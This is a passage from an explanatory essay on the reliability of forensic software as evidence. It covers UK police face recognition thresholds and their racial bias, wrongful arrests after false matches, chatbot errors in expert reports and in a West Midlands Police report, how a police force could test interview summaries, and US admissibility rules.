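| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person in another 1.6 percent of searches, but it also makes false candidates more than ten times as common, and most of the increase falls on Black and Asian people. The exact size of the gap between Black and white women is uncertain. The 9.9 percent rate for Black women comes from only 60 women, so the true rate could easily be 5 or 15 percent, and the 0.1 percent rate for white women probably reflects a single false match. But a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

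The test produced no false candidates at 0.90, but the actual rate of false candidates could still be as high as 0.7 percent, according to the formula for error-free tests and counting each of the 401 people only once.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If false matches are spread evenly across faces, a 2.7 percent chance of a false candidate in the test gallery becomes about 94 percent in the real database. If a few unusually common-looking faces cause most of the false matches, the increase will be much smaller. The mix of people in the real database also matters, because the laboratory balanced its test gallery by sex and ethnicity. The laboratory's percentages are therefore useful for understanding how the threshold works, but they don't reliably predict how many false candidates an officer will see.

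### The threshold that British police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold in response, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

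The Home Office refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but its published summary supports their account. According to the summary, "at the operational setting used by police" the software has an over 99 percent chance of finding a person who is in the gallery. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.85, where the bias was too small to measure reliably, it found 97.4 percent of the people who were in the gallery.

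The forces' complaint was justified if most of the lost leads were correct, but a rough calculation suggests that many were wrong. Suppose the stricter threshold was 0.90 and the laboratory's hit rates held for real police images. If 14 percent of searches produced a match at that threshold, the culprit must have been in the gallery in about 15 percent of all searches. The lower threshold would find almost the same culprits, but it produced matches in 56 percent of searches, so about 41 percent of all searches would have returned only the wrong people. However, police images are often worse than the laboratory's, and a correct match on a poor image may score below 0.90, so the stricter threshold could also have removed many correct matches. The council could have found out how many before it reversed the order by running images from solved cases at both thresholds.

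The Home Office published the test in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had been told about the bias only the previous week. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. APCC (2025), the association of police and crime commissioners, knew of no one harmed by the bias but attributed this more to luck than to design. The police were also using an old version of the software. The supplier said later versions had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

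The Home Office has since bought a replacement from IDEMIA, which it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. That assurance covers only those settings, so a force that lowered the threshold to get more leads could bring the problem back. The government also ordered an inspection of these searches, and a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) says inspectors will look for wrongful arrests. Forces had reported none to the council by November 2025. But in a case that became public in February 2026, police held Alvi Choudhury of Southampton for ten hours after face recognition linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes.

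### Edited faces, sketches and look-alikes

An operator can do more damage by changing the probe image than by changing the threshold. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school collected examples from American police departments in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). In 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. The picture was too pixelated to produce useful candidates, but a detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. Officers searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and chose a man from the candidate list, whom police then arrested. The officers' unit also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

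A search with Harrelson's photograph ranks people by how much they look like Harrelson. Its only connection to the thief is the detective's impression of a blurred picture. The man police arrested may have been guilty, but no published error rate applies to this procedure.

Garvie also found that officers pasted open eyes over closed ones, replaced an open mouth with a closed one from another photograph, and filled in missing parts of a face by mirroring the other half. Sometimes they merged photographs of two people who looked alike. At least half a dozen departments allowed searches with artists' sketches. The software doesn't distinguish invented features from those the camera recorded, so both affect the template. A high score may therefore reflect a candidate's resemblance to an added feature, such as the pasted eyes.

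Marking the position of the eyes by hand is a much less worrying change, because it adds no new features. The National Physical Laboratory's testers did this for 28 images, often because the software had failed to find the eyes, and included those searches in their results. A department that wants to crop or brighten its images could test the practice by editing photographs of known people in the same way and measuring how the error rates change. Any edit not covered by such a test takes the search beyond the tested conditions.

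American departments have also been careless with thresholds. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default threshold, the software wrongly matched 28 of the members, or about one false match for every 480,000 comparisons. At that rate, each search of a gallery of ten million photographs would produce about 20 false candidates. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter threshold of 99 percent. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer at the time, said it didn't use a threshold.

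### The documented wrongful arrests

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams and lists at least thirteen other people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match, for a total of at least fourteen. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, also counts fourteen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026, so the lists evidently differ in what they include.

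Fourteen is a minimum, since people can't complain about a search that police never mentioned. The AI Incident Database summarises a Washington Post investigation that found police had arrested hundreds of Americans after a face recognition match and seldom disclosed the search. Nobody knows how many of those arrests were mistakes. There is also no reliable total of American searches, so we can't calculate an error rate from the fourteen cases.

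Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when face recognition led them to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent about six months in jail before evidence that she had been in Tennessee ended the case. Her complaint, as described in McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), alleges that police treated the match as probable cause, the level of suspicion American law requires for an arrest, without corroborating it. If so, checking her whereabouts before the arrest could have cleared her.

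The investigation of Robert Williams went wrong at the line-up, which did not independently test the face recognition match. Detroit police searched with a dim still from a watch shop's security camera, and the software returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective showed that photograph in a line-up of six to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video, so the match and her identification both came from one recording. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

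Most of the people in these cases are Black, and the ACLU blames biased algorithms. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* puts more weight on bad procedure, noting that the top-ranked algorithms now perform very similarly across groups and that the Florida man, Robert Dillon, is white. Police connected Dillon with an attempt to lure a child more than 300 miles away, according to OECD's *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026). Both explanations are probably right. The UK test shows that an older algorithm at a low threshold can put Black women on candidate lists far more often than white women, and police don't necessarily buy the top-ranked product. Procedure matters too, because a less biased program would not have made anyone check where Lipps had been.

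### Whether "only a lead" is a good defence

Police forces and suppliers usually answer these criticisms by pointing out that a match is only an investigative lead. The Home Office, for instance, says that results from the national database are "not evidential" and that officers must always look for corroboration. Spelled out, the defence is roughly this:

1. The software only suggests people whom the police might look into.
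2. A human reviewer rejects the software's mistakes.
3. Officers arrest someone only if they find independent evidence.
4. The match itself never reaches court.
5. So a false candidate does little harm, and the search doesn't need the proof of accuracy that a court would expect from an expert.

The argument also depends on the searches being useful, and they probably are. New York's police department reported 9,850 requests for searches in 2019 and 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. A possible match doesn't solve a crime, but it can help investigators greatly in a murder case with no other suspects. Wilding and Boffey cite Home Office tests in which the UK's 2021 software update increased correct matches sevenfold. The Home Office also says that searches can identify missing or dead people when other methods fail.

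Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list, has better figures. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct and that police made 962 arrests. Unlike a detective searching old footage, an officer who gets a live alert can check the person's identity on the spot, so mistakes tend to come to light quickly. Shaun Thompson, whom London police wrongly stopped after an alert, says he needed 30 minutes to prove who he was.

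Face recognition can clear people too. Prosecutors in Florida charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a 2017 crash that killed his friend. Conlyn said he had been the passenger, and that a stranger had pulled him from the car. As The New York Times reported in 2022, his lawyer used software from the company Clearview AI to identify the stranger from police body-camera footage. The man confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Nobody appears to count such cases, or the suspects whom detectives drop when a search points to someone else. A ban would therefore prevent some people from being cleared, but that doesn't show that the safeguards in the defence work.

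**Human review.** In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested reviewers with software that the Australian passport office used to detect identity fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a candidate list of eight similar faces from a passport database, and had to pick out the same person or say that he or she was absent. Students were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, so practice alone seems not to help. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes.

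The reviewers' task is hard partly because the software has already removed the easy cases, as with close non-matches in fingerprint searches. In the earlier example, the culprit is absent in 600 searches. If reviewers wrongly accept someone in 5 percent of those searches, they pass 30 innocent people to investigators. Even if they also confirm all 400 culprits, about 7 percent of the confirmed matches are wrong.

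A second reviewer helps less if they know the first answer. In the 2020 paper *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human. Volunteers with labels could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as the others could, but a "same person" label made them readier to call any pair a match. In the UK procedure, an operator confirms a face before an investigating officer receives it, so the officer gets the kind of label that Howard and colleagues tested.

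Better-organised review can work very well. In a study published in 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 57 forensic facial examiners, 31 students and several other groups. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person gives a higher rating to a matching pair than to a non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings. But the examiners had three months and their own equipment, and they rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, unlike a detective who glances at the top candidate on a screen.

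**Independent evidence.** Police often follow a match by showing a witness a photo line-up. The ACLU points out that the software chose the suspect's photograph for its resemblance to the culprit, while the other five are fillers. A witness may therefore pick the suspect's photograph because it looks most like the person in the video. The ACLU attributes the Detroit arrests of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff partly to this problem.

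Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the culprit 60 percent of the time when he is in the line-up. If they pick an innocent suspect 5 percent of the time, an identification has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 5 = 12. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike found in a database of millions and they pick him 40 percent of the time, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and the identification adds almost no evidence of guilt. Phone records, a fingerprint or a receipt would be much better evidence, because looking like the culprit doesn't make them more likely to point to the wrong person.

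Detroit changed its rules after settling Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The city's face recognition searches have since dropped 91 percent from their 2023 level, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The drop could mean that officers had been running many searches they couldn't justify, or that they have given up some useful ones.

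A rule does not guarantee that officers look for further evidence. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treated face recognition only as a source of leads, according to Alain Vizcay Osorio's complaint. A detective nevertheless arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly on a match alone, and prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from such suits. The ruling gives officers a personal reason to follow the policy, although the person they arrested has to bring the case.

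The AI Incident Database lists several more such cases from the Washington Post's investigation, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who spent over 16 months in a Missouri jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. These cases don't show how often officers skip the search for other evidence. UK audits, which examine the safeguards more systematically, found inconsistent compliance, with weaknesses in oversight, training and record keeping, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

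Prosecutors rarely offer a face recognition match as proof, but it can shape the evidence they do offer. In Florida, undercover officers photographed a man who had sold them crack cocaine, and a face recognition search led them to Willie Lynch. At the trial the officers identified Lynch as the seller, and the jury convicted him. Lynch said they had the wrong man and asked for the other photographs the search had returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), an appeals court ruled against him because he could not show that anyone in those photographs resembled the seller, which he could hardly have done without seeing them.

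In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), by contrast, an appeals court ruled for the defendant. After a robbery in West New York, New Jersey, a detective sent a still from security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match. New York City's police then ran their own search and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him from a photo line-up. The prosecution said the search had only produced a lead, and the trial judge refused to order disclosure. The appeals court reversed that decision because flaws in the search could raise doubt about whether police had the right man and could point to other suspects.

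The court ordered the prosecution to hand over details of the software and its error rates, the original picture and every edited version, the candidate list with its scores, and the analyst's qualifications. With that material, a defence expert can check whether the picture resembled those in the software's tests, whether someone altered it, and how close the next candidates' scores were. The expert can't learn any of this from the witnesses' identifications. But the ruling binds only New Jersey's courts, and a defendant has to know about a search before asking for its records. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a defendant may also have to decide on a plea deal before a judge has ordered any disclosure.

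## Chatbots and other general-purpose models as sources of evidence

A face recognition program has one task, so its testers know roughly what to test. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot accepts almost any request in ordinary language. A detective could use one to add up a suspect's bank transfers, translate a threatening message and look up a football club's past matches. The total might be right while one of the matches never took place, so a single error rate for the model would be little help in judging its output on any of these tasks.

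A particular way of using a model can, however, be validated. The procedure then consists of the model version and its settings, the prompt (the wording of the request), any documents or web pages the model receives, and what the operator does with the answer. Changing any of these creates a new procedure, just as leaving out the thermometer check did for the Alcotest.

A large model produces its answer through billions of arithmetic operations that researchers can only partly interpret. Testing one is therefore more like testing a fingerprint examiner than a breath tester, and requires a black-box study.

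### Prompts that contain the answer

In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the victims' lawyers say that an expert for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to create more than 80 percent of his report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026), one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

Suppose that with this prompt the model writes a convincing defence of 3M 95 percent of the time when the company is blameless and 95 percent of the time when it is partly to blame. The likelihood ratio of such a defence is 95 ÷ 95 = 1, so reading it should not change anyone's mind about who was at fault. The expert might still have used the text to find arguments and then checked each one against the physical evidence. In that case his checks would be the evidence, and the court would need to hear about them instead.

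To give the output a known weight, a laboratory would have to fix the prompt before anyone knew which answer would help, test the model with that wording, and let operators change only the case material. If it wants analysts to write their own prompts in casework, it should also let them do so in the tests.

### Versions and repeated runs

The laboratories in the Caneiro case could say which versions of STRmix they had used. Chatbot users may not be able to do the same, because the company may replace the model behind the chatbot without telling them. A police force that tested a chatbot in January might be using an untested model by March. To avoid this, the force needs a frozen version, either one that the developer promises to keep unchanged or a downloaded model running on the force's own computers. Even a frozen model's answers can change if it searches the web, because the pages it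 finds can change from day to day. An operator should switch search off or save every page the model used.

When the force does change versions, running the old and new versions on the same test set and examining every changed answer would show whether the new one makes mistakes that staff have not learned to look for. Comparing overall scores isn't enough, because two versions could each fail on 6 of 300 test cases, and those could be 12 different cases.

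Answers can also vary when nothing has changed. A model builds its reply one token at a time, and the software usually picks each token partly at random from those the model rates as likely. An early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Operators can often reduce this randomness, though the way a company's servers process requests may still cause some variation.

Judge Schopf (2024) saw this variation in *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a family trust. The beneficiary argued that the trustee, his aunt, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have earned in a Vanguard fund and used Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Ranson couldn't remember his prompt, say what sources Copilot had used, or explain how it worked.

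Schopf entered a prompt into Copilot asking for the value of $250,000 invested in that fund from the end of 2004 to January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. These results could not explain why Ranson had a different figure. He might have worded the prompt differently or used an earlier version of Copilot, or the difference might have been chance.

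Schopf acknowledged that the variations were not large but went too far in thinking that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. The three figures differ by only about 0.3 percent, while laboratories that ran STRmix on identical files sometimes got ratios that differed by more than a factor of ten. The important difference is that laboratories have measured how much STRmix varies and can judge whether the variation matters, while nobody had given the court such measurements for Copilot.

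Close agreement would not have shown that Copilot was right, either. The fund's past returns are public, so the question has a correct answer, but the opinion does not compare the three figures with it. All three could be wrong by far more than they differ from each other. A spreadsheet with the fund's returns would have been a much better check, because anyone could inspect the data and the formula.

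Repeated runs help with random mistakes but not with consistent ones. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 10 percent of runs, at random. If the operator runs it five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent.

If a model gives the same wrong answers to 10 percent of questions every time, five runs will agree perfectly and the error rate will still be 10 percent. A laboratory should therefore run each test case several times and score the answers against ground truth. It should decide beforehand how many runs an operator will make in casework and what to do if the runs disagree.

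Ranson's evidence had bigger problems than any mistakes Copilot may have made. He had started his calculation more than three years too early, and his supplementary report ignored the $485,000 that the trust received when it sold the house. Accurate arithmetic would not have fixed these errors. Schopf rejected his figures before addressing the use of AI, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would do if an otherwise careful expert relied on a chatbot. Schopf nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing.

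### Defining a task that has right answers

Researchers can draw a representative sample of fingerprints from casework, but there is no natural collection of questions people ask a chatbot, so they have to define a task before they can build a test set. "Financial analysis" is too broad a task, whereas "calculate the growth of a stated sum from a supplied table of monthly returns" is narrow enough that researchers can assemble typical and difficult examples and work out the right answers independently. They should keep those examples private, since a model's training data may include published test questions.

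Some tasks have no usable ground truth. For example, nobody has a large set of factory explosions for which the correct division of blame is known, so nobody can measure how often a model divides blame correctly. An engineer could still test the model on smaller tasks within the investigation, such as finding every mention of a valve in the maintenance records.

Even with a well-defined task, a chatbot's wording seldom shows how much support an answer has. Weak evidence usually produces a low likelihood ratio from a DNA program and a low similarity score from a face recognition system, but a chatbot's guess can read exactly like a well-documented fact. When Schopf asked Copilot whether it was reliable, its reply began "[y]ou bet", followed by advice to consult experts about critical issues, neither of which measures its reliability.

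Testers can measure the problem by including questions that have no answer. They could ask about 100 football matches that took place and 100 that did not. If the model describes 15 of the imaginary matches as real, it has a false positive rate of 15 percent on this task. A test with only real matches would miss these errors, just as a closed-set test of examiners does. If the model states its confidence as a percentage, testers can check that too. About 90 percent of the answers it rates at 90 percent should be correct.

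### An imaginary match in a police report

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham had to advise whether supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, could attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police recommended keeping them out, and on 16 October the group agreed. After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. The police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

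Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, writes that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Copilot. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, the opposite. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Guildford first told members of Parliament that the match came from "social media scraping", then that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He later wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, and it saw evidence suggesting that its use was unauthorised. A saved prompt and answer could have settled where the match came from before Guildford gave evidence.

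The imaginary match cannot have caused the original ban, because it appeared in a report written a week later. But the Home Affairs Committee also found that an AI search had produced some of the questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played in November 2024. Those claims were in a letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. The letter described people being thrown into the river, which the later report blamed on Maccabi fans. However, Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

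People also made mistakes without Copilot. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had used 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot, though the committee's later evidence suggests that Copilot contributed to more of the errors. Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias, meaning that officers who already thought the fans were unusually dangerous had less reason to question a claim that supported this view.

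Anyone could have caught the West Ham error in a minute by checking a fixture list, so preventing it did not require a validation study of Copilot. The report also did not go through the force's normal safeguards. Some of its contents had bypassed the intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it.

The IOPC (2026), which investigates serious complaints about police, said in August that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The inspectorate's final report followed in September. It recommended strong quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, and new guidance telling members of safety groups to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). These recommendations are sensible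 if verification means checking the material against an independent source. The most senior level of the force approved the Birmingham report, and a reader who found the West Ham match plausible had no reason to question it.

### Whether a benchmark and an expert are enough

Nobody can validate every possible use of a chatbot, which is an argument for relying on two general safeguards instead. These are a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, and review by an expert in the subject. Experts already use search engines, textbooks and junior colleagues without measuring the error rate of each, and a separate study for every calculation would cost more than many lawsuits are worth.

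*EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) describes a man's lawsuit over an axe that he said had a defective design. His expert proposed a different design and used ChatGPT to confirm it. The manufacturer's side asked the federal court in New York to exclude the testimony as unreliable, and in 2025 the court refused. The ruling seems reasonable if the expert could defend the design without ChatGPT. The confirmation adds little, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would also have confirmed a bad design.

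A model can score high on a benchmark and still fail completely at the task in question. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions involve summarising testimony. A model that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right scores 98 percent. A model with a high score is still a better candidate for testing than one with a low score, and skill at one kind of summary is some evidence of skill at another. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two kinds are, as with tested and untested DNA mixtures.

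Expert review is useful only if the expert actually carries it out. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a federal court excluded an expert's report because it cited sources that did not exist. The lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools she said she did not understand how to use. The experts apparently had not checked them. Drug & Device Law's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) describes an earlier case, over a data breach at Marriott, in which an expert had fed data into a set of algorithms and "click[ed] 'Go'", which was not enough to satisfy Rule 702.

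Some courts ask whether the expert can explain the tool. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, described in material compiled for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had relied on two patent-scoring tools. The expert could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood how the other worked, but he gave its input factors equal weight without saying why they should affect a patent's value. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its papers, approved of the rule that an opinion based on AI fails if the expert cannot explain why the AI is reliable.

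For a large model, the best answer to that question is test results on the same task. An expert could explain perfectly how language models choose tokens without telling the court how often this particular model misreads an interview.

How much validation a task needs depends on how completely someone can check the output. An accountant who repeats every step of a sum in a spreadsheet doesn't need to know how often the chatbot gets sums wrong. Similarly, a lawyer can look up each citation. But an expert who checks whether a 500-page summary "looks right" may miss whatever the model left out, so the error rate matters a great deal. One study can cover many cases if they are the same kind of task, so validation doesn't require a new study for every question.

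### What a police force would have to test

Suppose a police force wants a model to summarise interviews with suspects for the prosecutor who decides whether to charge them. The force could not take an error rate from the legal literature. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, for example, call for independent validation but report no measurements of their own. Nor should it borrow a rate from an older model, which may have made more mistakes than the current one or different ones. It would have to run its own study, roughly as follows:

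1. Define the task. The model receives a corrected transcript of an interview in English and lists the suspect's admissions, denials and explanations, with the line number for each. It does not assess whether the suspect is truthful or recommend a charge.
2. Freeze the model version, settings and prompt. If the force plans to use automatic transcripts, it has to test the transcription software and the model together, because a missing "not" in the transcript can become an admission in the summary.
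3. Collect interviews from closed cases, including long ones, ones with interpreters, and ones in which the suspect changes his story or answers "no comment".
4. Have two lawyers listen to each recording and independently mark every statement that could affect a charging decision, without seeing the model's summary. A third lawyer settles disagreements. Their agreed list is the ground truth.
5. Run the model several times on each interview, and count invented admissions separately from missing denials, since they do different kinds of harm.
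6. Set the maximum acceptable error rates before looking at any results.

The number of interviews matters more than the number of statements, because mistakes within one interview may have a common cause. Imagine that the force tests 300 interviews and finds no serious mistakes. The upper bounds from the formula for error-free tests are:

| Kind of interview | Number tested | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
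|---|---|---|
| All interviews | 300 | 1.0% |
| Suspect gives an alibi | 60 | 4.9% |
| Interpreter present | 30 | 9.5% |
| Alibi given through an interpreter | 6 | 39% |

If the force conducts 20,000 interviews a year, an error rate of 1 percent would mean about 200 seriously wrong summaries, even though the study found none. The study provides almost no assurance for interviews in which suspects give an alibi through an interpreter. The force could test more of these interviews or keep them out of the system. If two lawyers each spent two hours on every interview, the original 300 would take about 1,200 hours of legal work, which is a lot for one case but not for a system that will handle 20,000 interviews a year.

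The force should also score summaries that officers wrote by hand, because officers leave things out too. Suppose officers miss an important denial in 8 percent of interviews and invent an admission in 0.1 percent, while the model's rates are 3 percent and 1 percent. The model makes fewer mistakes overall but invents ten times as many admissions, the mistake most likely to get an innocent person charged. A prosecutor might reasonably reject its summaries, or accept them only if someone checks every admission against the recording.

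That check also needs testing. The force could insert false admissions into some summaries and measure what share of them officers catch during a normal shift. If officers catch 80 percent, and catch the model's own inventions at the same rate, the rate of invented admissions falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Missing denials are harder to catch because the summary has no line to check, so an officer has to go through the whole interview to find them. That takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

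Finally, the force should find out whether the summaries change charging decisions. In each of 200 cases, it could give one prosecutor the summary and another the full transcript, and compare their decisions. Prosecutors disagree even when they have read the same thing, so a third should also read the full transcript. If the two who read the transcript disagree in 10 percent of cases, and the one with the summary disagrees with a transcript reader in 18 percent, the summaries probably account for much of the difference. The force would then need to check how many of those extra disagreements were charges that a prosecutor with the full transcript would not have brought.

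## What courts do with untested uses

The police force in the last example had tested its model on only six interviews in which a suspect gave an alibi through an interpreter, too few to show that the model works on such interviews. An officer will eventually use it on another one, and a prosecutor may want to show the summary to a jury. An American judge can exclude the summary until someone proves that the model works on such interviews, or admit it and leave the defence to tell the jury about the missing tests. In the second case, lawyers say that the objection "goes to weight", meaning that it affects how far the jury should believe the evidence, not whether the jury hears it.

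### How an admissibility hearing runs

In a federal court, a dispute over expert evidence usually goes like this:

1. Before trial, the party that wants to use the evidence, called the proponent, discloses the expert's opinion and the reasons for it.
2. The other party asks the judge to exclude it. If nobody objects, the judge will normally admit it without looking into the method.
3. The judge decides whether to hold a hearing or to rule on the written reports.
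4. At a hearing, with no jury present, the proponent's expert explains the method and how people have tested it. The opposing lawyer questions the expert and may call another. The judge can consider material that a jury could not hear, since most evidence rules do not apply at this stage.
5. The judge decides whether the proponent has shown that the evidence more likely than not meets each requirement of Rule 702.
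6. If the evidence gets in, the opponent can still attack it in front of the jury. An appeals court will overturn the ruling only if the judge abused his or her discretion, so two judges can rule in opposite ways on similar facts and both survive an appeal.

Since the proponent carries the burden, the opponent need not show that an untested tool makes mistakes. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee he chairs, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, wants to add the more-likely-than-not standard to Rule 104(a), the general rule on admissibility. That standard has so far come from a 1987 Supreme Court decision. The standard for authenticity is much lower. The proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, so a genuine printout from an untested use will easily pass.

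In states that follow *Frye*, judges mostly ask about general acceptance when a technique is new, so once courts have accepted a program, a party may be able to introduce results from a new use of it without a hearing.

### Whether missing tests go to weight

It is reasonable to leave the matter to the jury, because no case exactly matches the test samples, judges are rarely scientists, and excluding evidence can keep something true and useful from the jury. But the ruling rests on the assumptions that jurors can judge how much the missing tests matter, that cross-examination will show them, and that the defence can examine the tool well enough to know what to ask.

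Take the first assumption. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant left a DNA sample at 1 to 100, and the program's likelihood ratio would be 1,000 if the sample resembled those in its tests. It doesn't, and nobody has measured what the ratio should be instead:

| Likelihood ratio for this kind of sample | Odds that he left it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
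| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

A juror who hears only that the sample is unusual cannot tell which of these rows applies. Jurors who start out believing that DNA examiners err once in 10 million cases, as people did in the study Koehler described, will probably stay near the top row.

Cross-examination can reveal that tests are missing but can't supply their results. A good lawyer can quickly establish that nobody has tried the program on six-person mixtures. The analyst may then honestly answer that he knows of no reason why a sixth person should matter much, and only an experiment could show whether he is right. A witness who only operated the program may not be able to answer at all.

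The third assumption depends on what access a court orders, and defendants have had very uneven luck with that.

A court can sensibly admit the output and let the factfinder decide how much weight to give it when the case falls between tested conditions that gave similar results. This approach is much harder to defend when the proponent has to extrapolate beyond the tested conditions.

Federal rule-makers amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly to stop judges from passing such questions to the jury too quickly. Furman explains that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as matters of weight for the jury to decide. The amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule and tightened the requirement of reliable application. In its note on the amendment, the committee said many earlier rulings had applied the rule incorrectly.

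A federal judge therefore can't answer an objection about an untested use just by saying that it affects the weight of the evidence. The judge must first find that the method is reliable enough for that use, and the jury then considers any remaining doubts. In 2021, before the change, the appeals court in Gissantaner left doubts about small DNA contributions to cross-examination. A court following the same reasoning now would first need to make a finding about contributions of that size. But the amendment doesn't specify how closely the tests must match the case, and appeals courts will usually defer to a judge who makes the finding on thin evidence. The amendment also doesn't bind state courts, which try most American crimes, though some states have copied it.

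### Sharpened video and a bang in the night

Prosecutors in Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with murder after a shooting outside a bar in 2021 left three people dead. He said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone, but the footage was blurry, so the defence hired a video editor, Christopher Booth, who sharpened it with AI software from Topaz Labs.

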